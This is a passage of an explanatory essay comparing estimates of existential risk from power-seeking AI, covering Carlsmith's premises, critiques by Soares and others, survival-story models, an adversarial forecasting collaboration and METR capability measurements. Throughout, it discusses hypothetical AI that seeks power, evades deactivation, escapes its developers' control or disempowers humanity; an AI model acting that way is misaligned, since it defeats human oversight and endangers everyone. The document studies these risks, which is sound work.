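Superforecasters are generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, asked a group of them to review Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, funded the project. The superforecasters first forecast alone, then questioned one another's views and updated their figures in May 2023. The table gives the group's median for each premise.

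| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians imply a 42 per cent chance that all three are true, twice his 21 per cent. With Power-Seeking included, their medians imply a chance of about 10 per cent that misaligned AI will do a trillion dollars of damage, which is still close to his 14 per cent. The estimates diverge widely when Disempowerment is added, which cuts his running total to 5.4 per cent and theirs to 0.5 per cent.

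The last column uses division because the probabilities are multiplied together. The disagreement about Disempowerment affects the product most. Going from 40 to 5 per cent cuts it by a factor of 8, more than the differences on Power-Seeking and Catastrophe combined. Catastrophe has the largest gap in percentage points, 55 compared with 35 for Disempowerment, but going from 95 to 40 per cent cuts the product by a factor of only 2.4. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's figure for Disempowerment and kept their others, their product would have been 1.7 per cent.

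When Good Judgment asked for the probability that all six premises are true, the median answer was 1 per cent, five times the product of the medians for each premise. One reason for the difference could be that the median of several forecasters' products need not equal the product of their medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90 and 10 per cent, another gives them 10 and 90, and a third gives both 20. Their individual products are 9, 9 and 4 per cent, so the median product is 9 per cent. But the median for each premise is 20 per cent, so the product of the medians is 4 per cent.

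A forecaster's own estimates can also be inconsistent. Someone who forgets to assume the earlier premises when judging the later ones will get a product that is too low, and may give a higher figure when asked about the whole scenario. We cannot tell from the medians how much of the fivefold difference comes from each cause.

The wording of the question also affects the estimates. The superforecasters gave an 80 per cent chance that people could build APS systems by 2070, but only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by then. They gave a 6 per cent chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. Multiplying 6 per cent by 40 per cent gives 2.4 per cent, more than double their answer about the six premises, though the later deadline accounts for some of the difference.

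Carlsmith moved a little towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust their forecasts on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He also regarded Catastrophe as largely a philosophical question, and skill at predicting elections or wars does not obviously help someone judge whether a future under AI control would be bad.

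### The multiple-stage fallacy

Other reviewers thought Carlsmith's own estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI partly blamed the multiple-stage fallacy, which is the mistake of reaching too low a probability by splitting a claim into many steps and giving each step too low a conditional probability.

Someone who wants to sound uncertain might give every step about 50 per cent. Three such steps multiply to 12.5 per cent and six to 1.6 per cent, even if both lists describe the same event. Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5 per cent falls between these two figures and worried that it reflected the method more than the evidence.

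His example of the fallacy is the forecaster Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the contest into stages that Trump would have to survive. But if Trump survived the early stages because he was a very effective campaigner, that would also help him in the later ones. So a forecaster who assumed that Trump had survived the early stages should have been much more confident that he would survive the later ones. Soares thinks the same applies to AI. If the first few steps of a predicted disaster happen as described, the person who predicted them probably understood something important, so the later steps should be given high probabilities.

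Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by including a shorter version of his argument with three premises: people will be able to build APS systems by 2070 (to which he gave 65 per cent), alignment will be much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems (35 per cent), and deployed misaligned systems will disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20 per cent). Multiplied together, these again come to about 5 per cent. Soares gave the same premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, for a total of about 77 per cent. Most of the remaining chance of survival came from the possibility that AGI would take longer than he expected.

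Soares then tried the six-premise version, with quick estimates of 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent. The product was 69 per cent, so adding three steps lowered his result by eight points even though he was on guard against the fallacy. That drop is much smaller than the difference between 5 and 77 per cent, most of which comes from what the two men believe about AI. Soares expected alignment to be extremely hard, for example, and thought that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone.

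Carlsmith's shorter version is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't affect his overall estimate. He was already used to thinking in six premises when he wrote it, and he deliberately kept the probabilities in the two versions consistent. A better test would give the six premises to one group and the three premises to another, then compare the overall probabilities they reach.

### Carlsmith's replies

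Carlsmith answers that using fewer premises can cause the opposite mistake, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. He imagines a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. It makes sense to split this prediction up because it really does require several unlikely events, and someone who considers it only as a whole may not notice how many.

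On this view, a good list, whether long or short, has a separate premise for each thing that could independently fail, and it states any common cause that links them. In the Trump case, his skill as a campaigner should have been a separate premise. Carlsmith thinks the AI argument needs at least two or three steps, because reasonable people can be unsure about each of three different questions: whether AGI arrives soon, whether alignment is hard and whether people fail to cope. He also doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when AGI arrives.

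But he accepted one of Soares's points about correlation. He said he had been thinking of changing his figure for Disempowerment, because worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may overlap more than he had assumed with worlds in which it takes over. With his other figures unchanged, he would have had to raise this one from 40 to about 78 per cent to reach an overall probability of 10 per cent.

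Carlsmith also points out that the product, like the one in Dung's argument, is only a lower bound on the risk. For example, someone might cause a catastrophe by accidentally deploying a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy. Soares thinks such routes add significantly to the risk. Carlsmith doubts that they make up more than half of it, and says he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false.

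### Asking how humanity survives

Carlsmith also negated his premises, to check whether people give low probabilities to frightening claims because scepticism sounds respectable. In this version, humanity avoids the catastrophe if APS systems prove impossible to build by 2070, if the incentives to build them are weak, if alignment is not so hard, or if any of the other premises fails. The resulting probability of avoiding it is about 95 per cent.

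Soares objected that this doesn't solve the original problem. Survival now requires only one success out of six, so giving each a 50 per cent chance implies that humanity is 98 per cent likely to survive. He suggested an argument in which survival requires all of three things: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent multiply to a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, for example if AGI arrived within 20 years but alignment turned out to be easy. If so, 22.5 per cent is too low, for the same reason that Carlsmith's own product understates the chance of catastrophe.

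Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, compared the problem to a strategy board game. Good players look for win conditions, positions from which they are very likely to win, as well as checking whether the next move will lose the game. Lifland similarly wanted to ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy AI that disempowers humanity. Avoiding disaster with one system does not achieve this if another company can build a dangerous one the following year. He thought readers of Carlsmith's premises would tend to picture a few particular systems and overlook how many people might build others.

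Lifland gave the six premises probabilities of 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 30 per cent. Carlsmith agreed that a stable state of this kind matters, but thought estimating the chance of a good future would raise too many other questions, such as whether people will misuse aligned AI. Lifland accepted that his framing would make the project harder, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

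### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues focus on survival. Their argument for doom has two premises, and humanity survives if either is false. They describe two ways each premise could be false.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. They doubt this because researchers are making rapid progress with a great deal of talent and money, and AI may help to improve AI.
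- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. But the ban would have to hold across the world, while each country and company had a reason to break it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity. They expect competition for resources, and human attempts to control AI, to create conflict between its goals and ours.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity. The difficulty is that small risks add up over the thousands of years they have in mind. A 0.1 per cent chance of destruction each year, for example, becomes a 63 per cent chance over a thousand years.

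Cappelen and colleagues compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident prevention. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only if something passes through a hole in every slice. They calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

One of their examples is an "alignment fan", who gives technical plateau a 10 per cent chance of success, cultural plateau 20 per cent, alignment 50 per cent and oversight 40 per cent. The chances of failure are therefore 90, 80, 50 and 60 per cent, and the probability of destruction is:

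0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

Someone who gives every story a 50 per cent chance gets a probability of destruction of about 6 per cent. A pessimist who gives each story 10 per cent gets 66 per cent, and an optimist who gives each one 90 per cent gets 0.01 per cent. The optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each story, but their probabilities of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561.

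Cappelen and colleagues use these calculations to challenge optimists. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a plateau of either kind will save us. To keep the probability of destruction below 5 per cent, that person must be more than 90 per cent confident that alignment or oversight would work if both plateaus failed. Cappelen and colleagues think difficulties with each story make this much confidence hard to justify.

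Survival stories are still subject to the multiple-stage fallacy. Destruction requires several failures in a row, so a person who gives every story a 50 per cent chance will halve the probability of destruction by adding a fifth story. Soares complained about this structure, in which survival needs only one success.

### Are the stories independent?

The calculation does not require the stories to be independent, as long as each probability takes account of the earlier failures, but this is easy to get wrong. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and alignment and oversight each have an 80 per cent chance of success in a careful world and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. Overall, each has a 50 per cent chance, so someone who treated them as independent would expect both to fail 25 per cent of the time. In fact both fail 34 per cent of the time, because if alignment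 fails, the world is more likely to be careless, and the chance that oversight succeeds drops to 32 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the problems facing alignment and oversight overlap. AI systems in conflict with humanity, for example, will be harder to monitor as well as less friendly. One story's success can also undermine another. They imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Without a disaster, nobody bans further research, and developers later build a system that gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

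The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh questions whether one success is enough. She compares some AI risks to a financial crisis, in which weaknesses build up across many connected institutions until a shock sets off a collapse. No single bank has to be powerful enough to wreck the economy. If governments, armies and companies all come to rely on AI in this way, a technical plateau might leave them just as fragile. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that AI capable of causing extinction slowly would already be too powerful to count as a technical plateau. This keeps the calculation consistent but makes a technical plateau less likely, because progress would have to stop earlier.

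### An upper bound and a lower bound

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) objects that the list of stories may be incomplete. He describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and beyond anyone's control, in which humanity survives because the others would resist any system that tried to take over. Cappelen and colleagues had counted this as oversight, but it doesn't involve people reliably detecting and disabling dangerous systems. Broadening the definition of oversight to include it would help only if the person estimating the probability of oversight had also considered this kind of future.

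Dung treats survival stories as giving an upper bound on the probability of destruction, because missing one makes the estimate too high, and arguments like Carlsmith's as giving a lower bound, because missing a route to disaster makes the estimate too low. Dung recommends using both. If someone's lower bound is 30 per cent and their upper bound is 6 per cent, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

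Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons not to come, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but probably won't. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people have plenty of experience of friends missing parties but none of civilisations surviving extremely powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues are also willing to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story.

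Both bounds depend on accurate probabilities for the stories and premises included. *Defending Alignment* disputes one of these probabilities, arguing that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that 90 per cent confidence in alignment is unreasonable. Nation-states also have conflicting goals and seek power, but that alone does not show that they will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another partly because their power is comparable, and that humans might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

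It is also unclear what someone who knows nothing about the inputs should assume. Giving each story an even chance of success yields a 6 per cent probability of destruction. But there are five possible results, since any of the four stories might be the first to succeed or all might fail, and treating these as equally likely gives 20 per cent. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the relationships between the layers make the probability of doom under this kind of indifference higher than it first appears. He also distinguishes risk from uncertainty. On the usual understanding of these terms, a gambler faces risk when betting on a fair die, because the probabilities are known, and uncertainty when the number of sides is unknown. Estimates of AI doom are much more like the second case.

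### What the numbers are good for

Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. Raising the first five premises by only ten percentage points each and treating Catastrophe as certain brings the total to nearly 13 per cent, while lowering all six by ten points brings it to 1.6 per cent. He also warned that the people he talked to most about AI were mostly already worried about it. These estimates are too unreliable to settle a decision that would be right at 5 per cent but wrong at 2.

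Carlsmith published his probabilities anyway because phrases such as "significant risk" are even harder to discuss. Two people can both call the risk significant when one means 1 per cent and the other means 50. Probabilities for individual premises also let readers calculate how new evidence should change the total. Carlsmith chose 65 per cent for Possibility before the release of ChatGPT. Someone who now considers that premise certain and keeps his other figures gets a total of 7.9 per cent, or 9.9 per cent if they consider Incentives certain too. The other figures might also need to change, since faster progress leaves less time for alignment research.

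Separate probabilities can also guide decisions that a total cannot. Two people might both put the probability of destruction at 20 per cent, but one might see a ban as the main hope of avoiding it, while the other might see oversight that way. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the first has a reason to prepare to use any serious AI accident to build support for a ban, while the second has a reason to fund better ways to detect and disable misaligned systems.

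The main use of these probabilities is to show where people disagree. Multiplying the probabilities for the first three premises gives 42 per cent for the superforecasters' medians and 44 per cent for Lifland's estimates. After all the premises, the products are 0.2 per cent and 30 per cent. Agreeing on when APS systems will arrive, or how hard alignment will be, would hardly reduce that difference. The forecasters would need to discuss what happens after people deploy misaligned systems, especially whether those systems could take control from humanity and keep it.

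## Where exactly do the worried and the sceptical disagree?

Estimates for Carlsmith's premises show roughly where forecasters disagree, but not what would change their minds. Two studies have looked into this. In one, sceptics and worried experts debated for eight weeks. In the other, researchers used language models to compare arguments from podcast interviews with people who had often never met.

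### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3 per cent chance, the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent, and neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments. In April and May 2023 the institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to look together for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

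The project had 22 participants, 11 sceptical and 11 concerned. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all given extinction from AI a probability below 1 per cent in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The search for them began with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's position and suggest questions on which they might disagree. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

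Hardly anyone changed their mind. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the two groups still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each group's list of the other side's best arguments was much the same as the other side's own list. Both said, for example, that the sceptics relied on the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence. Adversaries in other fields often continue to disagree too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about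 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent gave answers too complicated to classify.

The project defined "existential catastrophe" more narrowly than Carlsmith does. The term covered extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below 1 million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under AI rulers they can't remove would not count, so we learn little from the project about Carlsmith's Catastrophe premise. But the strict definition does not explain the gap between the two groups. When the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, the median answer was 32 per cent among the worried and 1 per cent among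 the sceptical.

### Measuring a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030. They measured how much someone should expect to change their mind on learning the answer, and called this the value of information. A question scores well only if the answer matters and the person is unsure of it. This is stricter than the sense in which people sometimes call a question a crux, which requires only that one answer would change their minds, however unlikely that answer is.

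Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent. They think a certain question has a 20 per cent chance of turning out "yes", which would cut their estimate to 6.2 per cent. A "no" would raise it to 29.7 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates have to average out to the present one:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

The estimates a person would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to their current estimate. Otherwise, the person would already have a reason to change it. In the example, a "yes" would move the estimate by 18.8 percentage points and a "no" by 4.7, for a weighted average movement of about 7.5 points. The researchers compared each question with a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. They used a logarithmic scale because they thought a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per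 cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18. On that scale, the question in the example is about 5 per cent as informative as the crystal ball. Half the concerned participants had at least one question about that informative, and half the sceptics had one that was nearly 10 per cent as informative as the crystal ball.

The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance that they will later put it at 1 per cent, because a one in ten chance of 1 per cent already accounts for the whole 0.1 per cent.

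The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning five named alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. The sceptics' next most informative questions were whether anyone would develop technology lethal enough to cause extinction and whether an AI system would swing an election by itself. The concerned group's were about war between major powers and tests for dangerous AI abilities. The median member of either group would have learned nothing from six questions, including whether the US government would require testing before deployment and whether American economic growth would average 4 per cent a year.

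### The best crux

A question can matter to both sides without its answer bringing them closer together, so Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much closer each of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant should expect to be after learning the answer. The best question was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". This was the best question for 49 pairs, while the runner-up was best for only seven.

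The pair in the middle of the range consisted of two people with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Present estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance that testers would find the abilities at 15 per cent, and Yael put it at 31.5 per cent. The researchers combined these into one estimate of about 22 per cent. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than at present. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35 per cent, or about 1.2 points.

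A positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would react much more strongly. They should expect to converge only because 2030 will more likely pass without such a finding, which would make Yael slightly less worried. Other sceptics would take a positive finding more seriously than Blake. It would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but the median sceptic also gave the finding only a 1 per cent chance.

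Answering some questions would probably widen the gap. If at least three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, concerned participants would be greatly reassured, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their views at all. The researchers will probably not do this, so the concerned group would probably become slightly more worried and the sceptics' views would stay the same.

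Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. One longer-term question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070. Ten participants said this would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Both the worried and the sceptical groups were divided. Some participants thought such growth would mean that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was close.

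A single question can settle most of a large disagreement about extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's full report describes an imaginary pair, Alice and Bob, who put the risk at 1 and 40 per cent. Both think extinction is 90 per cent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1 per cent likely otherwise, but Alice gives the growth a 1 per cent chance and Bob 44 per cent. Finding out whether it happens would remove nearly all their disagreement. The institute also suggests that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find such a question, because if one existed they would already disagree less, but the example shows that this does not follow. Unlike Alice and Bob, the real participants also disagreed about how much each event should change their estimates.

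### Behind the gap

Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that people could build powerful AI by 2100, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected the remaining tasks, slow progress in robotics and delays in deployment to hold AI back for a long time.

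The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Sceptics accepted that an AI system could have a goal that gave it a reason to kill everyone, but saw no compelling grounds to expect this rather than indifference or benevolence. Concerned participants appealed to instrumental convergence. The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill all humans and how well society would respond to warning signs. Much of this concerns Carlsmith's Power-Seeking and Disempowerment premises, on which the superforecasters who reviewed his report also differed sharply from him.

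The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. For the next thousand years, the median was 40 per cent in the concerned group and 30 per cent among the sceptics. For the period before 2100, the medians were 35 and 7.6 per cent.

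Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, whereas concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted demonstrations.

The researchers studied twenty-two people, chosen partly because they disagreed, so we can't infer from their answers how common either view is or how most experts would respond to eight weeks of discussion. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the crux questions. They also considered one event at a time, but someone unmoved by each of three warning signs might be alarmed by all three together. Finally, they were predicting their own reactions, and people can be wrong about what would change their minds.

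### Events since 2023

The question about METR remains open until the end of 2030, but some of the other forecasts have already proved too slow. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, on AI and other subjects, and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI progress.

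Faster progress weakens the sceptics' argument that dangerous AI is far off. But the two groups' forecasts have been equally accurate, which gives no reason to trust either group more about catastrophe. Many of the questions about AI capabilities would also do little to settle the disagreement, whatever the answers. In 2023, the median concerned participant gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20 per cent. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, but participants had said this would barely affect their estimates of the risk. Their median estimates if it happened were 20 per cent for the concerned group and 0.12 per cent for the sceptics.

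### Sorting premises by type

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in existing interviews instead of recruiting people who disagreed. They used nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, dating from 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, and its guests have included many prominent AI researchers and executives. They used language models for most of the analysis, which had four steps.

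1. Models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. Two models separately listed the guest's conclusions and the premises for each, including implicit ones. A third model compared the two lists with the summary and produced a final version.
3. The models paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one on the same topic and asked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for premises that conflicted.
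4. They classified each conflict as a root if it did not depend on any other, or as derivative if settling another conflict would remove it.

The models also sorted premises and conflicts into five types. The table gives an example of each type and its average share across pairs of arguments about existential risk. The figures for definitional premises are what remains after subtracting the others.

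| Type | Example, in paraphrase | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Factual: what is or was the case | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecast: what will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Causal: what brings about or prevents what | Good AI systems can be used to stop rogue ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
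| Evaluative: what is good or bad | Contact with real people is better than contact with AI | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional: what a term covers | A claim that nobody can test is speculation, not science | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, far more than their share of the premises. Speakers cited many facts but disagreed about them relatively rarely. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, had only four types, with no separate one for forecasts. Separating forecasts matters because people can often check a claim about the present now, but may have to wait decades to check a forecast.

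Two doctoral students checked the models' work on 30 of the summaries. They first extracted the arguments themselves, then reviewed the models' versions. They accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. In an earlier round, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. The check covered only how the models broke summaries down into arguments, not how they sorted disagreements into types, which the main results depend on.

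### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One pair is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. LeCun argues that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. He expects developers to build systems as smart as a cat first and to add safeguards as they go, much as engineers made jet engines safer over decades. If some systems go rogue, he thinks people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more, even as the software modified itself, and that people might not get a second chance after a failure.

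The models found seven conflicts between these arguments, three of them roots.

- Forecast: will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Causal: can good AI systems stop rogue ones, so that people recover from failures?
- Factual: people have found countermeasures to past technologies, but does that pattern apply to a risk that allows no second chance?

The other four questions, including whether jet engines or perpetual motion machines are the better comparison, depend on the first. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men agree that extinction is unacceptable but disagree about how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures.

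This summary of a long dispute is useful, but parts of the coding are doubtful. The two premises behind the first root do not contradict each other, because AI could improve gradually and still keep modifying itself. The third root is labelled factual, but it is about whether the past is a guide to the future, so the 19 per cent figure may overstate how often speakers disagree about facts that anyone could look up.

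The conclusions may not conflict either. LeCun says the risk is manageable, while Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee permanent safety. An airline passenger can believe both things about flying. Part of their disagreement may be about how much safety is enough when everyone's life is at stake, a question of values that the coding did not capture.

Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types include no separate category for disagreements about what counts as evidence. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments for existential risk as untestable and contradictory, while Yudkowsky describes step by step how an AI system might escape its developers' control. The models coded the first conflict between them as factual, though it is largely about what counts as evidence.

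The method has broader limits. The reasons guests give one interviewer may differ from their private ones, and podcast guests do not represent experts in general. The models also had to guess what speakers left unsaid, including 42.5 per cent of the value judgements. The researchers did not test whether any premise was true, so their count of causal disagreements cannot show who is right about the causes.

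### Where the studies agree

Both studies suggest that the dispute is mainly about what AI will do and how people will cope, and much less about whether extinction would be bad. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the forecasters were estimating the probability of an event, which depends little on their values. But some of their comments suggest that the two sides share values. One sceptic called a 1 per cent risk high, and another thought a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

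The podcast method can also detect disagreements about values when they are prominent. In the debate about AI companions, these disagreements made up about a third of the conflicts, although the sample was small.

The podcast guests and the forecasters also disagreed over some of the same questions. The most common causal story among the pessimistic guests was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans. Optimists replied that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and it does not evolve. The forecasters were likewise divided over timing and goals, and over whether people would catch dangerous systems in time.

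Koçak and colleagues are fairly hopeful about disputes of this kind, because evidence can correct forecasts and research can test causal claims. The adversarial collaboration gives less reason for hope. Its participants often disagreed about what an event would mean as well as whether it would happen, so they could see the same news and still disagree as much as before. New evidence is more likely to reduce disagreement if people agree in advance how each possible result should change their estimates.

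## What does the evidence say about capability, alignment and power-seeking?

Deciding in advance what a result would mean also helps someone checking a premise on their own. The literature on AI risk is now so large that a reader can find a study to support almost any view, and deciding in advance makes it easier to resist the temptation to judge a study's importance by its result.

1. State the premise precisely enough that it could turn out to be false. "AI is becoming dangerous" fails this test, because nobody could say what would contradict it.
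2. Before searching, write down what would count for the premise and what would count against it.
3. Find the premise's best defence and its best criticism.
4. Compare the strength of the evidence with the strength of the premise. A study of one kind of programming task can't establish a claim about every kind of work.
5. Record the date of the evidence and which AI systems it concerns, because a result about last year's systems may not hold for this year's.

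It also helps to trace each report to its origin. In November 2026, newspapers and bloggers discussed METR's assessment of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Someone who counted each article separately would have mistaken one piece of evidence for several.

The table applies the second step to the first four of Carlsmith's premises.

| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
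|---|---|---|
| Possibility | AI systems outperform the best professionals at long, open-ended projects | Progress on such projects stops for years despite heavy investment |
| Incentives | Buyers prefer agents that plan whole projects to sets of narrow tools | Narrow tools do the same work as well and as cheaply |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems pass their developers' tests but seek power in new circumstances, despite serious efforts to prevent it | Ordinary training reliably prevents power-seeking in new circumstances |
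| Power-Seeking | Deployed systems acquire money, computers or access that nobody meant them to have, and do great damage | Systems with many opportunities to do this leave them alone |

### Possibility

Much of the recent evidence about whether people can build Carlsmith's APS systems concerns AI agents, which use tools and take many steps towards a result with little human direction. METR measures agents by their time horizon. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has each agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by the time people needed, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

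The time horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

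*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR needed the new set because its older one could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

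Critics doubt that these figures mean much outside the tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complained in January 2026 that the tasks were contrived and that METR had timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) has since examined part of the second complaint. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* reran the analysis without assuming that METR knew exactly how long each task takes a person. The results show that the speed of progress is better established than the level reached. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of 27 hours, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

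The complaint about contrived tasks is harder to answer. METR (2026) pointed out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months require people to work together. None of them involves a long exchange with a manager, so even a three-year horizon would not show that a system could do a person's job for three years.

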